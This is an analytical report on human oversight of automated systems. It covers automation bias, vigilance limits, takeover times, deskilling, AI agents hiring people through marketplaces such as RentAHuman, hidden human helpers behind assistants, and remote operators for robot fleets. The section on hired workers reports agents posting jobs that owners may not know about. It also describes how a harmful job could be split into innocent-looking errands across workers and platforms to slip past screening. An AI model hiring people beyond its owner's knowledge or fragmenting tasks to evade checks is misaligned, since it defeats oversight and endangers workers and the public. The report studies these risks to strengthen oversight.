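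In one experiment, an AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds in the same experiment, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

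Newer AI has not changed this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them more recent. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

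In most of these experiments, the person could overrule a correct answer. Someone who can only add a veto, as in the calculation from Anthropic's experiment, can't lower the number of dangerous actions stopped, though they may stop some good ones. But someone who can approve actions the machine has flagged can lower that number. Yan also tested this, with a group in which a model let eight safe actions through and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved 46% of those seven. A user whom Claude asks to approve a blocked action could likewise let a dangerous one through.

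### Monitoring

People who stop approving each step often watch the agent instead. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they monitored the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Research on vigilance gives little reason to rely on such monitoring. Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) had already reported the half-hour limit that Bainbridge described. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and missed more and more of its occasional double jumps.

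Having other work to do harms monitoring at least as much as boredom does. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability was constant and about four fifths when it kept changing. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. A developer who answers e-mail while an agent works is in the worst of these positions, with other work to do and a system whose reliability is constant.

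Watching an agent closely also has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated websites with manipulative designs, such as defaults that favour the seller. Supervision helped them avoid these designs, mainly because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. But it took a lot of mental effort and narrowed their attention, so they noticed fewer of the manipulations themselves. Eight participants said they often missed things while switching between a panel showing the agent's plan and another showing its actions.

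The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who passively monitor a system lose awareness and skill, which makes them slow or unable to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made route decisions for a simulated car trip with a computer adviser, which then failed. The computer's share of the decision varied: some participants chose for themselves, some chose with its advice, some consented to its choice, some could only veto it, and others had no part in the decision.

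After the failure, participants who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had seen the relevant facts but understood them less well. Participants who had kept some part in the decisions lost less understanding. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss mainly to passively receiving information about a problem instead of actively working on it. Answering an approval prompt corresponds to consenting to the computer's choice, which should preserve some awareness, but only if the person thinks about the choice before agreeing.

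### Taking over

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pools 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over when an automated car asks them to. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average, and averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and faster when the situation was urgent.

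The average is a poor basis for design because some drivers need much longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 38 metres in 2.7 seconds and 357 metres in 25.7 seconds.

A driver can also take the wheel before understanding the traffic. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed people clips of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the scene. People placed the other cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to 7 to 12 seconds. Their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip.

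This experiment is closer to remote operation than to driving, because a remote operator also starts with an unfamiliar scene on a screen. *FleetScape* allowed drone pilots five seconds to grasp a situation, which looks short by comparison. Real operators may need even longer than the people in the experiment, because their video can lag and they can't feel how the vehicle is moving. In remote assistance, where the vehicle controls its own movement, the operator can take those 20 seconds if the vehicle can wait safely. An operator who is driving remotely at speed doesn't have that much time.

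### Loss of skill

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people lose the skills they no longer use. Some of the most direct recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI tools can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such tools routinely in late 2021 (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*). They compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the tools arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

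Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that over-reliance on AI might partly explain it. The study was observational and compared different patients at different times. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions that factors other than AI may have contributed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

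| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's performance from before they had AI to after. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

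Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The loss may therefore be a habit of relying on the marker, which fades once the marker is gone. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a real loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. That is nearly as large as the Polish fall, although the two studies counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady over three years, but doctors may have been improving anyway in that time, which could have hidden a loss.

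Studies of pilots suggest that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising an instrument failure. Hand control can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand, and long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots.

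For someone who answers a robot's calls, diagnosing a fault is the equivalent of the pilots' weak point, and it matters more than being able to move the parcel. A fallback operator may handle parcels all day and still lose the ability to diagnose an unusual fault if the software always suggests the cause.

### Remedies and what they cost

Deciding before seeing the machine's answer is a direct remedy for automation bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways of making people think first: delaying the AI's answer and showing it only on request. Together, the three designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than simply showing an explanation did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Deciding first also removes much of the time that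 AI saves. It suits a radiologist reading an image better than a developer facing a hundred prompts a day, who can hardly write down each command before seeing the agent's version.

Planted test errors give reviewers problems to find more often and show them how well they are doing. In a 2007 follow-up to their work on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of searches with frequent targets and immediate feedback. People then found more targets when targets became rare again, but they also raised more false alarms. Feedback may also help code reviewers. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the catch rate for hidden defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may account for some of the increase.

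If the alertness that follows a visible failure fades after a single correct task, occasional planted errors will not keep reviewers alert all day, but they can still measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. A reviewer who handles 100 prompts a day, two of them planted, produces 40 results in 20 working days, which is enough to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 14%. Someone has to write convincing test commands and make sure they can never run, and reviewers may resent the deception if nobody has told them that some prompts are tests.

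Asking people for fewer, larger decisions is consistent with the contrast between prompts and plans, but a decision can be too large. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation at intermediate points in a task with confirmation only at the end. Among 48 participants, intermediate confirmation shortened the task by 13.5%, and 81% preferred it.

In a third group in Yan's experiment, participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. Their rate of blocking excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who decided on each action individually. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11 but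 didn't reliably save time once setup was included. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully random.

More information in the prompt may help, if people read it. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line comparisons of code changes are less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review, though these developers may simply be more careful. Evidence on explanations from the AI is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but their 2026 analysis found that people improved more with AI that explained its answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

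Doing a task by hand from time to time preserves skill and also helps people monitor the automation. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants take over the engine gauges from the automatic system for ten minutes. Afterwards, the participants caught more of the system's failures. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 51% already choose to work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

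Dividing the work may be better than having a person check all of it. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the experiments also differed in other ways. For a coding agent, the classifier could check the commands while the user checks the plans. Users would then get even less practice at reading commands, but they would still have to read them whenever repeated blocks sent the agent back to manual approval.

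## Field reports of AI agents that hand tasks to hired people

AI agents also hire people to act for them, for example to make a phone call or deliver a drink. People who approve or monitor an agent know they are dealing with one, but these workers often can't tell who the client is. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes the five steps of a task handover on RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people.

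1. The agent finds that it cannot finish a task, for instance because someone has to telephone a library to confirm its opening hours.
2. It writes an instruction that gives the price and the proof it wants, such as the time of the call.
3. It reaches the website through an API, an interface through which programs send each other requests. It can search for workers by skill, place and hourly rate and book one, or post the task for anyone to apply.
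4. It pays into escrow, which means that the website holds the money until the task is complete.
5. The worker sends the result, and the agent checks it and carries on.

The weakest steps are the first, noticing a problem, and the last, checking the work. An agent that doesn't notice a problem, as often happened on HiL-Bench, will not hire anyone to solve it. Once the work is done, the agent usually has only the worker's word or a photograph as evidence, because it cannot inspect the result in person.

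A company can also keep its own workers behind an assistant. The user gives the agent a task, and a contractor quietly completes it.

### Human concierges

Meta's test of human callers for its AI assistant Muse is the best-documented case. *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, describes internal posts about the test. In September 2026, Meta turned the feature on for half of its employees, who had to join an opt-out group if they didn't want it. A vice-president wrote that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests. She said the rate for AI calls was lower but gave no figure, and neither the number of calls nor the definition of success is public. Her account is reasonable evidence that human callers did better, but it doesn't show how much better.

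Many of the employees' objections concerned privacy. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, reports that one tester shared information assuming that only the AI would use it, and learned only after the call that a person had made it. Meta assured employees that the contractors had received a lot of training in keeping data safe. One employee replied that training is not a security mechanism. Meta had advertised that Muse gives each user an isolated computer in the cloud, but that isolation does little to protect information that a contractor reads out over the phone.

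Another employee asked Muse to negotiate an internet and cable bill, then found in the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference. The vice-president admitted that starting without proper disclosure "was a miss" and said Meta had temporarily withdrawn the feature.

Meta's spokesperson called employees' response "overwhelmingly positive", which is hard to reconcile with the posts that Reuters and Koebler quote. Reporters have reason to pick the angriest posts and a spokesperson to ignore them, so nobody outside Meta knows what share of employees objected. The withdrawal is more certain because Meta had no reason to invent it.

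Human callers would also be hard to provide at Muse's scale. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* reports that Muse was downloaded more than ten million times in little over a month. If 1% of that many users asked for one ten-minute call a day, the calls would occupy more than 2,000 people for eight hours a day without a break.

Companies have relied on hidden human helpers before. Media reports estimated that people did about 70% of the tasks of M, an assistant that Facebook tested a decade ago, which is about twice the share of Google's Duplex calls that involved people in 2019. The two figures count different things, so the lower one doesn't show progress. Shivam reports that Duplex could signal an operator when it was stuck, and that experienced operators supervised it live on each new kind of task until it performed well enough. Some of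 the people involved in Duplex calls may therefore have been training it rather than stepping in because it was stuck.

Shivam also describes how TechCrunch reporters tested Perplexity's shopping service by asking it to buy toothpaste. The first attempt failed after three hours because the product was out of stock, and the second took eight hours. Perplexity acknowledged "occasional" human support but would not say how often people stepped in. A press test like this can show that people are involved, but two orders are too few to estimate how often the service fails.

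Some start-ups now openly offer human help. Dazzle, led by the former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer, hires people to check its agent's recommendations and finish what the agent can't, according to Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, which draws on a CNBC report. In Mayer's example, a customer wanted a new roof, a repaired window and a glass table top. The agent mixed up the two kinds of glass and tried to work out whether the table top would fit in the window, a mistake that a person corrected within seconds.

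Accounts differ on who caught the mistake. Vesti.bg credits the person, while Сизов (2026) writes in *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів* that Dazzle's software flagged the task and passed it on. This was a successful escalation if the software flagged the task, but only luck if the person noticed the mistake unprompted.

Duckbill sells human help to other companies that build agents. Its API divides each task into pieces small enough for an ordinary adult to do reliably, and the company then tracks what happens. Wajo uses people to make phone calls and to get agents past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep automated visitors out. The executives of all three start-ups were describing services they sell and gave no failure rates, so their remarks are poor evidence of how well the human help works, though they are good evidence of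 what agents still cannot do reliably.

### RentAHuman

RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims the company reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, according to *RentAHuman*, a page by its investor Y Combinator. That is four cents per user a month, and it is the company's income rather than the workers'. Registering also does not mean being hired. Mehta and Deshkumar collected every public listing on 20 February 2026 and found 303, while the site reported 539,000 registered workers.

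One listing can hire hundreds of people, and the 303 listings offered 12,049 places between them. There were still about 45 registered workers for each place. Mehta and Deshkumar's totals are inconsistent, but by any of them workers had filled fewer than 3% of the places, and there were at least a hundred applications for every place filled. The homepage advertised "12,049 total bounties", so "bounties" apparently meant places rather than listings. *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks*, published by Semafor, gives a figure of more than 11,000 job ads, which may come from the same counter. Its examples, taken from WIRED, include counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. These are hardly typical, since the median price in February was $25 per worker and more than a third of listings offered under $10.

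One of the two researchers also applied to a listing that asked people to follow an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot with the application, but was neither accepted nor paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no filled places, which Mehta and Deshkumar take as a sign that clients often collect free work from applicants. One application isn't enough to establish that, and a client may also close a listing after finding someone elsewhere or losing interest.

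The number of clients that are AI agents is uncertain. About a third of the February listings (99) came through an API key or a direct connection for agents, and the rest came through the ordinary website. The median gap between listings was four minutes in the first group and 34 minutes on the website. The shorter gap suggests automation, but a person with a simple script can post just as quickly. After the first week, the first group's share of listings fell to about a quarter.

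By 31 May, the site had more listings, but many had been cancelled. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings, 980 from RentAHuman and one from a rival site, Human Pages. Another rival, GoHireHumans, had none. About a fifth of the listings were promotions, offers of services or posts that asked nobody to do anything. Just over half of the remaining 779 were already cancelled. Most of the evidence on agents hiring people through marketplaces therefore comes from a single young website. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) rightly calls for studies of other platforms and periods before anyone generalises.

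RentAHuman has since moved towards larger projects. Y Combinator's page lists recordings of household chores for training robots, photographs taken in shops, and errands for supplies. Some customers are AI and robotics companies that need data. Collecting data for them is a more ordinary business than having agents hire people on their own initiative.

### Businesses that an agent helps to run

The same page mentions an "AI-managed laundromat" as an operational experiment. According to the page, such projects teach the company how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. The page gives no results and names no one who could overrule the agent, so the example shows only that RentAHuman is trying such a project.

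Semafor's report describes a smaller case, in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. The organisers could presumably have cancelled the order, and little would have gone wrong if they had missed it.

In *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), Hayden Brown, the chief executive of the freelance marketplace Upwork, says that clients' agents had been posting job ads there without much success. Brown also predicts that demand from agents will grow, but this claim is less credible than the first because Upwork would benefit from the growth.

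An owner can overrule an agent's hiring only if they know about it. Mehta and Deshkumar found seven software and design jobs from an account called "Cursor Agent", apparently posted from inside a code editor. They suggest that a developer might not know that a coding assistant was hiring people. Escalating to the owner only above a fixed spending limit would often miss this, since a $25 job would fall under most limits. Hiring a person should itself trigger escalation, because the price is a poor guide to what the person could do. Mehta and Deshkumar similarly propose that the agent's software should require explicit human approval before it uses a marketplace for hiring people to do high-risk kinds of work.

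### What a hired person can judge

Human oversight usually means that a person can see a machine's plan and stop it. Here the hired person sees only one instruction, so they can take part in the task without being able to oversee it. In Mayer's glass table top example, the person at Dazzle could correct the mistake because they saw that the customer wanted both a window and a table. If the agent had instead hired someone to order a sheet of glass of a certain size, that worker would have had no reason to object, and the customer would have received the wrong glass.

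Harmful jobs can be split in the same way. Suppose one worker checks whether a house has its lights on, another asks a neighbour when the owners will be back, and a third hires a van. Each errand has innocent explanations. If a job has five steps and each worker has a 5% chance of recognising the job's purpose, there is about a 23% chance that at least one worker will recognise it. If that worker refuses, the agent could book another applicant, since the February listings had a median of 29 applications each. The replacement would not know that anyone had refused.

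*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that platforms screen for combinations of harmless-looking steps. This would help when all the steps go through one platform, but an agent could avoid the screening by ordering each step from a different company. Obvious misuse is easier to screen for. Seven simple rules, based on signs such as suspicious wording or a demand to communicate outside the site, flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and Mehta and Deshkumar judged only one of these to be harmless. They wrote the rules after studying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

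There is a good case that hired people still make agents safer when harm is visible within the step they carry out. A caller can hear that a receptionist has misunderstood, and a courier can decide not to hand over a parcel when something at the door looks wrong. An agent using only digital tools would have nobody to notice such problems. People also answer to the law and their consciences, and some will refuse work that a program would carry out. But workers have no information about the other steps in the task, so they can't recognize harm that depends on those steps.

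Showing workers more of the job would improve their judgement, but it conflicts with the privacy that Meta's employees wanted. A caller who knows why a user needs a doctor's appointment can more easily notice that the agent has chosen the wrong clinic, but the user may not have wanted a stranger to know the reason. Duckbill's small tasks could limit what each worker learns about a customer, which would also make it harder for the worker to object. With the user's consent, a company could give one trained person per job all the details and keep the other workers' instructions narrow. That person would cost more than an ordinary hired worker, which is probably why the companies described here emphasise small tasks.

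### Consent, proof and liability

Users can't consent to a human helper they don't know about. Vesti.bg points out that people may tell an AI things they would not tell another person, so the label "AI assistant" can mislead them. Asking Meta's tester before each handover would have helped much more than a general notice in the terms of service, and it would have added only one prompt to a task that takes a person several minutes.

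Workers know even less about their clients. In February, 300 of the 303 listings in RentAHuman's records labelled the client "human", including all 99 that came through the automated channels. Workers who would rather not work for a machine, or who would ask more questions if the client was one, had no way to tell. By May, 72 of the 779 listings named an agent or bot as the client, but the labels came from the clients or the platform, and nobody had verified them.

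Clients can't easily verify the work, so they demand proof. Of the 779 listings YeckehZaare studied, 37% required a photograph, 31% required proof of the worker's identity, and 24% required the use of an account such as a social media profile. The figures don't separate proof from the task itself, so a photograph may have been what the client was paying for.

| Requirement | Client labelled as agent or bot (72 listings) | Client labelled as human (676 listings) |
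|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 75% | 45% |
| Photograph | 57% | 35% |
| Repeated checks | 39% | 17% |
| Proof of a purchase or payment | 14% | 10% |
| Proof of location | 3% | 12% |

The evidence is too weak to conclude that agents watch their workers more closely than humans do. The 72 listings came from only 20 client names, and without the name with the most listings, repeated checks were less common among agents (8%) than among humans (17%). Research fieldwork made up 42% of the agents' listings and 8% of the humans', which probably explains much of the difference in physical work.

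The proof also protects only the client, which can require a worker's identity while using a display name it can change at will. In February, one automated account posted under three names. Escrow does not help an applicant who does the work before the client accepts them. Mehta and Deshkumar would therefore stop clients from closing a listing that has applicants without paying or formally rejecting those applicants.

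This imbalance matters most when someone gets hurt. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists as an open question who is liable when an agent's instructions are unlawful or dangerous. The agent's owner may not have known about the instructions, and the marketplace may argue that it only introduced the two sides. Witnesses saw the worker, and the client may have the worker's identity on file, so the worker is the easiest to blame despite having known the least about the job. A worker injured on the same errand would have only a display name to claim against.

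## Company records and workers' accounts from robot fleets

Robot fleets need help all day, so their owners keep people on duty to answer calls, whereas an AI agent that hires someone for an errand may never deal with that person again. Outsiders see only the figures that companies choose to publish, but workers' accounts fill some of the gaps.

### One failed pick

Plus One Robotics sells vision software for robot arms that pick parcels, and a service in which remote workers called crew chiefs help robots that get stuck. *Robots Work, People Rule*, by Plus One engineers Suay, Majumdar and Grollman, describes what happens when a pick fails.

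1. The system detects the failure and puts a request in a queue.
2. A crew chief opens the request in a web page and sees the same image as the robot.
3. The crew chief clicks on the item that the robot should pick, or uses a menu to report that the problem needs another kind of intervention.
4. The robot picks that item and goes back to working alone.
5. The system stores the request and the answer, and the engineers later use them to retrain the vision model.

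When a crew chief helps remotely, the robot is working again within five or six seconds. If someone has to walk to the robot, the fix can take minutes or longer. The engineers tested the system at a working site after training its vision model on about 9,000 images. Of roughly 36,000 picks, about 23,000 (64%) needed a crew chief's help. At six seconds each, the remote answers would take 38 person-hours, while two-minute visits to the robot would take about 770. These are the vendor's figures from one site with a newly trained model, so they are a poor guide to how often a mature system needs help.

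In a 2024 interview with Robotics 24/7, Plus One's chief executive, Erik Nieves, said the robot calls a person before attempting a pick if its confidence is too low. He also said that when an arm working for the parcel carrier DHL picks up two parcels at once, the conveyor runs backwards and puts them in a reject bin. An employee sorts them by hand while the robot continues, so nobody has to respond within seconds.

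Magazino's TORU robot, which fetches and stores shoe boxes, has three levels of help, according to the British Footwear Association's *How robots solve challenging situations*. The robot first tries to solve the problem itself, using the experience of the whole fleet. If it can't, perhaps because a compartment is out of reach, a warehouse employee receives the robot's location and a short tutorial on a mobile device. In the hardest cases, Magazino's remote staff look at the robot's sensor data and guide the employee by video call or chat. Plus One turns to a remote worker first because a click takes little effort and often solves the problem. TORU's problems more often require physical help, so the remote expert mainly advises the person next to the robot. Magazino claims that TORU handles the "vast majority" of difficulties alone, but gives no rate.

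Amazon's Vulcan robot picks items from fabric storage units and stows new ones in them. According to *Stow* (2025), a technical paper on Amazon's stowing robot, small conveyor belts in the gripper reverse to pull an item back if a collision keeps it from going in. The robot then returns the item to a buffer for another attempt. Amazon says that Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of items it stores, and can ask a "human partner to tag in" when it can't move one. The share of items that need a person's help could differ from 25%, because Amazon's figure counts each type once, however often it sells, and because Vulcan's software tries to identify unsuitable items in advance.

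### What seven companies told the Senate

Driverless vehicle companies were even less forthcoming when Senator Edward Markey asked them in February 2026 about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. He sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published that March, is based on their answers.

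All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Tesla replied that the figure would reveal trade secrets, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, suggested that the companies withhold the figures because they would show how limited the systems are. Both explanations may be right, since competitors and the public could both use the figures to judge the technology.

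At most of these companies, people assist the vehicles remotely but don't drive them. They offer guidance, approve a proposed move or clarify a confusing scene. At Waymo, the work ranges from checking that a cabin is clean to deciding whether a car may pass an emergency vehicle, according to etn.se's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*. A typical exchange takes a few seconds, and the car usually solves the problem before the assistant answers.

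A single call rate could therefore mislead. If a car makes ten calls and withdraws nine, a critic could count ten failures and the company could count one. Companies could avoid this by publishing answered and withdrawn calls separately.

Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in the Philippines. A specialised team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing.

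Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* treats this staffing ratio as support for Waymo's claim that its software is in control nearly all the time. If all 3,000 cars were on the road, 70 people could give each one at most 1.4 minutes of attention an hour. That is still enough for eight ten-second calls, so the ratio doesn't show whether a car calls for help several times an hour or hardly ever.

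Waymo is the only one of the seven with assistants overseas, and those assistants need a local driving licence rather than an American one. Markey's office considers this unsafe because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo says it trains its assistants in American traffic rules, according to The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*. A licence mostly certifies that someone can drive, which a remote assistant doesn't do, so good training could be a better qualification. But nobody outside the company has published a test of whether Waymo's training is good enough. Motional exempts a few assistants from its licence requirement because physical disabilities prevent them from getting one.

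The companies also reported how long data takes to travel one way between a vehicle and an assistant.

| Company | Usual delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 | not reported |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 | not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | not reported |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | not reported |
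| Zoox | not reported | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | not disclosed | not disclosed |

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay would matter a great deal to someone steering the car remotely, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. No study has established a limit for remote assistance, where the main delay is probably the several seconds a person needs to understand an unfamiliar traffic scene. An extra tenth of a second because the assistant is in the Philippines adds little to that. Several companies design their vehicles to pull over if the connection fails or becomes too slow, but this helps only when the vehicle can reach a safe place by itself.

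Every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. The companies' assurance is credible when the vehicle can detect the danger itself, such as a pedestrian in its path. It is much less credible when the vehicle has called for help because it can't interpret the scene, since it then has little to check the answer against.

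Tesla's operators can also drive a car remotely, at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla calls this the "final escalation maneuver", for rare cases when everything else has failed, and says it lets operators move a car promptly out of a bad position. The low speed reduces the risk, because a car at 10 miles an hour moves only about 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. Still, delay matters more in remote driving than in any other work the companies described, and Tesla didn't disclose how long its delay is. According to etn.se, Waymo also permits remote driving at low speed but has used it only in training.

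Markey is campaigning for stricter rules, and the report's language reflects that. But its strongest finding, that seven competing companies all received the same question and none answered it, doesn't depend on his interpretation.

### Do calls become rarer?

Companies mostly report improvement in their published figures, but they choose different measures, so it is hard to compare fleets. All the figures in this table come from the companies.

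| System | How often it needs a person | Time per intervention | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus One, early test | 64% of picks | 5–6 seconds | not published |
| Magazino TORU | not published | minutes, for remote support | not published |
| Amazon Vulcan | not published | not published | not published |
| Baemin delivery robots, Seoul | during 0.8% of distance travelled | not published | more than 20 |
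| Serve delivery robots, United States | a third less than before | not published | not published |
| Waymo | refused to disclose | a few seconds | about 43 |
| Tesla | refused to disclose | not published | not published |

Waymo's figure of 43 cars per assistant is the size of the fleet divided by the number of assistants on duty. It isn't a measured fan-out, because some of the cars may be parked and nobody has published how long the others wait for help.

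Suay and colleagues tested directly whether a system learns from people's answers. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses objects or detects ones that aren't there. The original model scored 0.95 on images like those it was trained on but only 0.58 on images from the working site. After retraining on the crew chiefs' answers, it scored 0.82 on the site's images and still 0.95 on the original kind. This is good evidence that the answers improved the model's object detection. The paper doesn't report whether the robots then called for help less often, which would also depend on the gripper and the threshold for asking.

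Plus One selects which interventions its models learn from, because not every answer makes good training data. Nieves gives the example of a burst box, where a robot that had learned to pick up the loose contents one by one would put them on a conveyor built for parcels and cause trouble further along.

Robots from Baemin, a South Korean food delivery service, covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, according to The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026). The headline wrongly presents this as a share of journeys. If a robot needs help for 20 metres of every 2.5-kilometre trip, it covers 99.2% of the distance alone but needs help on every trip. The figure also leaves out time spent waiting for help, because a waiting robot covers no distance.

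Interventions per delivery have fallen to an eighth of their level when the service began in February 2025. Over the same period, the number of robots that one operator can oversee rose from two or three to more than 20. If each robot still makes deliveries at the same pace, an operator with eight times as many robots would handle about as many interventions as before.

Baemin's operators used to watch every robot continuously, but now the system gives them a task only when a robot needs help. This spares them constant monitoring, which people do badly, but they start each task without having watched the robot beforehand. The company says the change made deliveries faster but doesn't report whether operators now make more mistakes.

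Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 delivery robots in American cities, says a new AI model cut human interventions by a third, according to Boursorama's *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*, a translated Reuters report. But BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery, not the robot* points out that Serve has not published how often humans intervene. The cut could be from three interventions per delivery to two, or from three per hundred deliveries to two.

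Calls are unlikely to disappear altogether. Nieves thinks a warehouse that had taught its robots every product could run without people for about two days, until a new package or promotional wrapper arrived. He sells human supervision, so he has an interest in this view, but Waymo's experience supports it. As the company expanded to 15 American cities, its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

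The number of calls can fall much faster than the work they require, because the remaining calls tend to be the hard ones. Suppose that 90 of every 100 calls take six seconds each and the other ten take three minutes each, for a total of 39 minutes. If the robots learn to handle 80 of the easy ones, the number of calls falls by 80%, but the work falls only to 31 minutes. A manager who relied on the call rate and gave each operator five times as many robots would roughly quadruple the operator's workload. The share of calls that are hard would also rise from a tenth to half. Companies should therefore set the number of robots per person by the total time that calls take, including the time to understand each situation, and should track how that time changes as the easy calls disappear.

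### The work and the pay

Nieves says Plus One's robots have to make at least 25 picks a minute. If 1% of those picks needed help and each call took six seconds, a crew chief with 28 robots would answer seven calls a minute and be busy 70% of the time. At that rate, the crew chief would answer more than 3,000 calls in an eight-hour shift, each based on a single image. Nobody has published figures on how accurate crew chiefs are at this pace.

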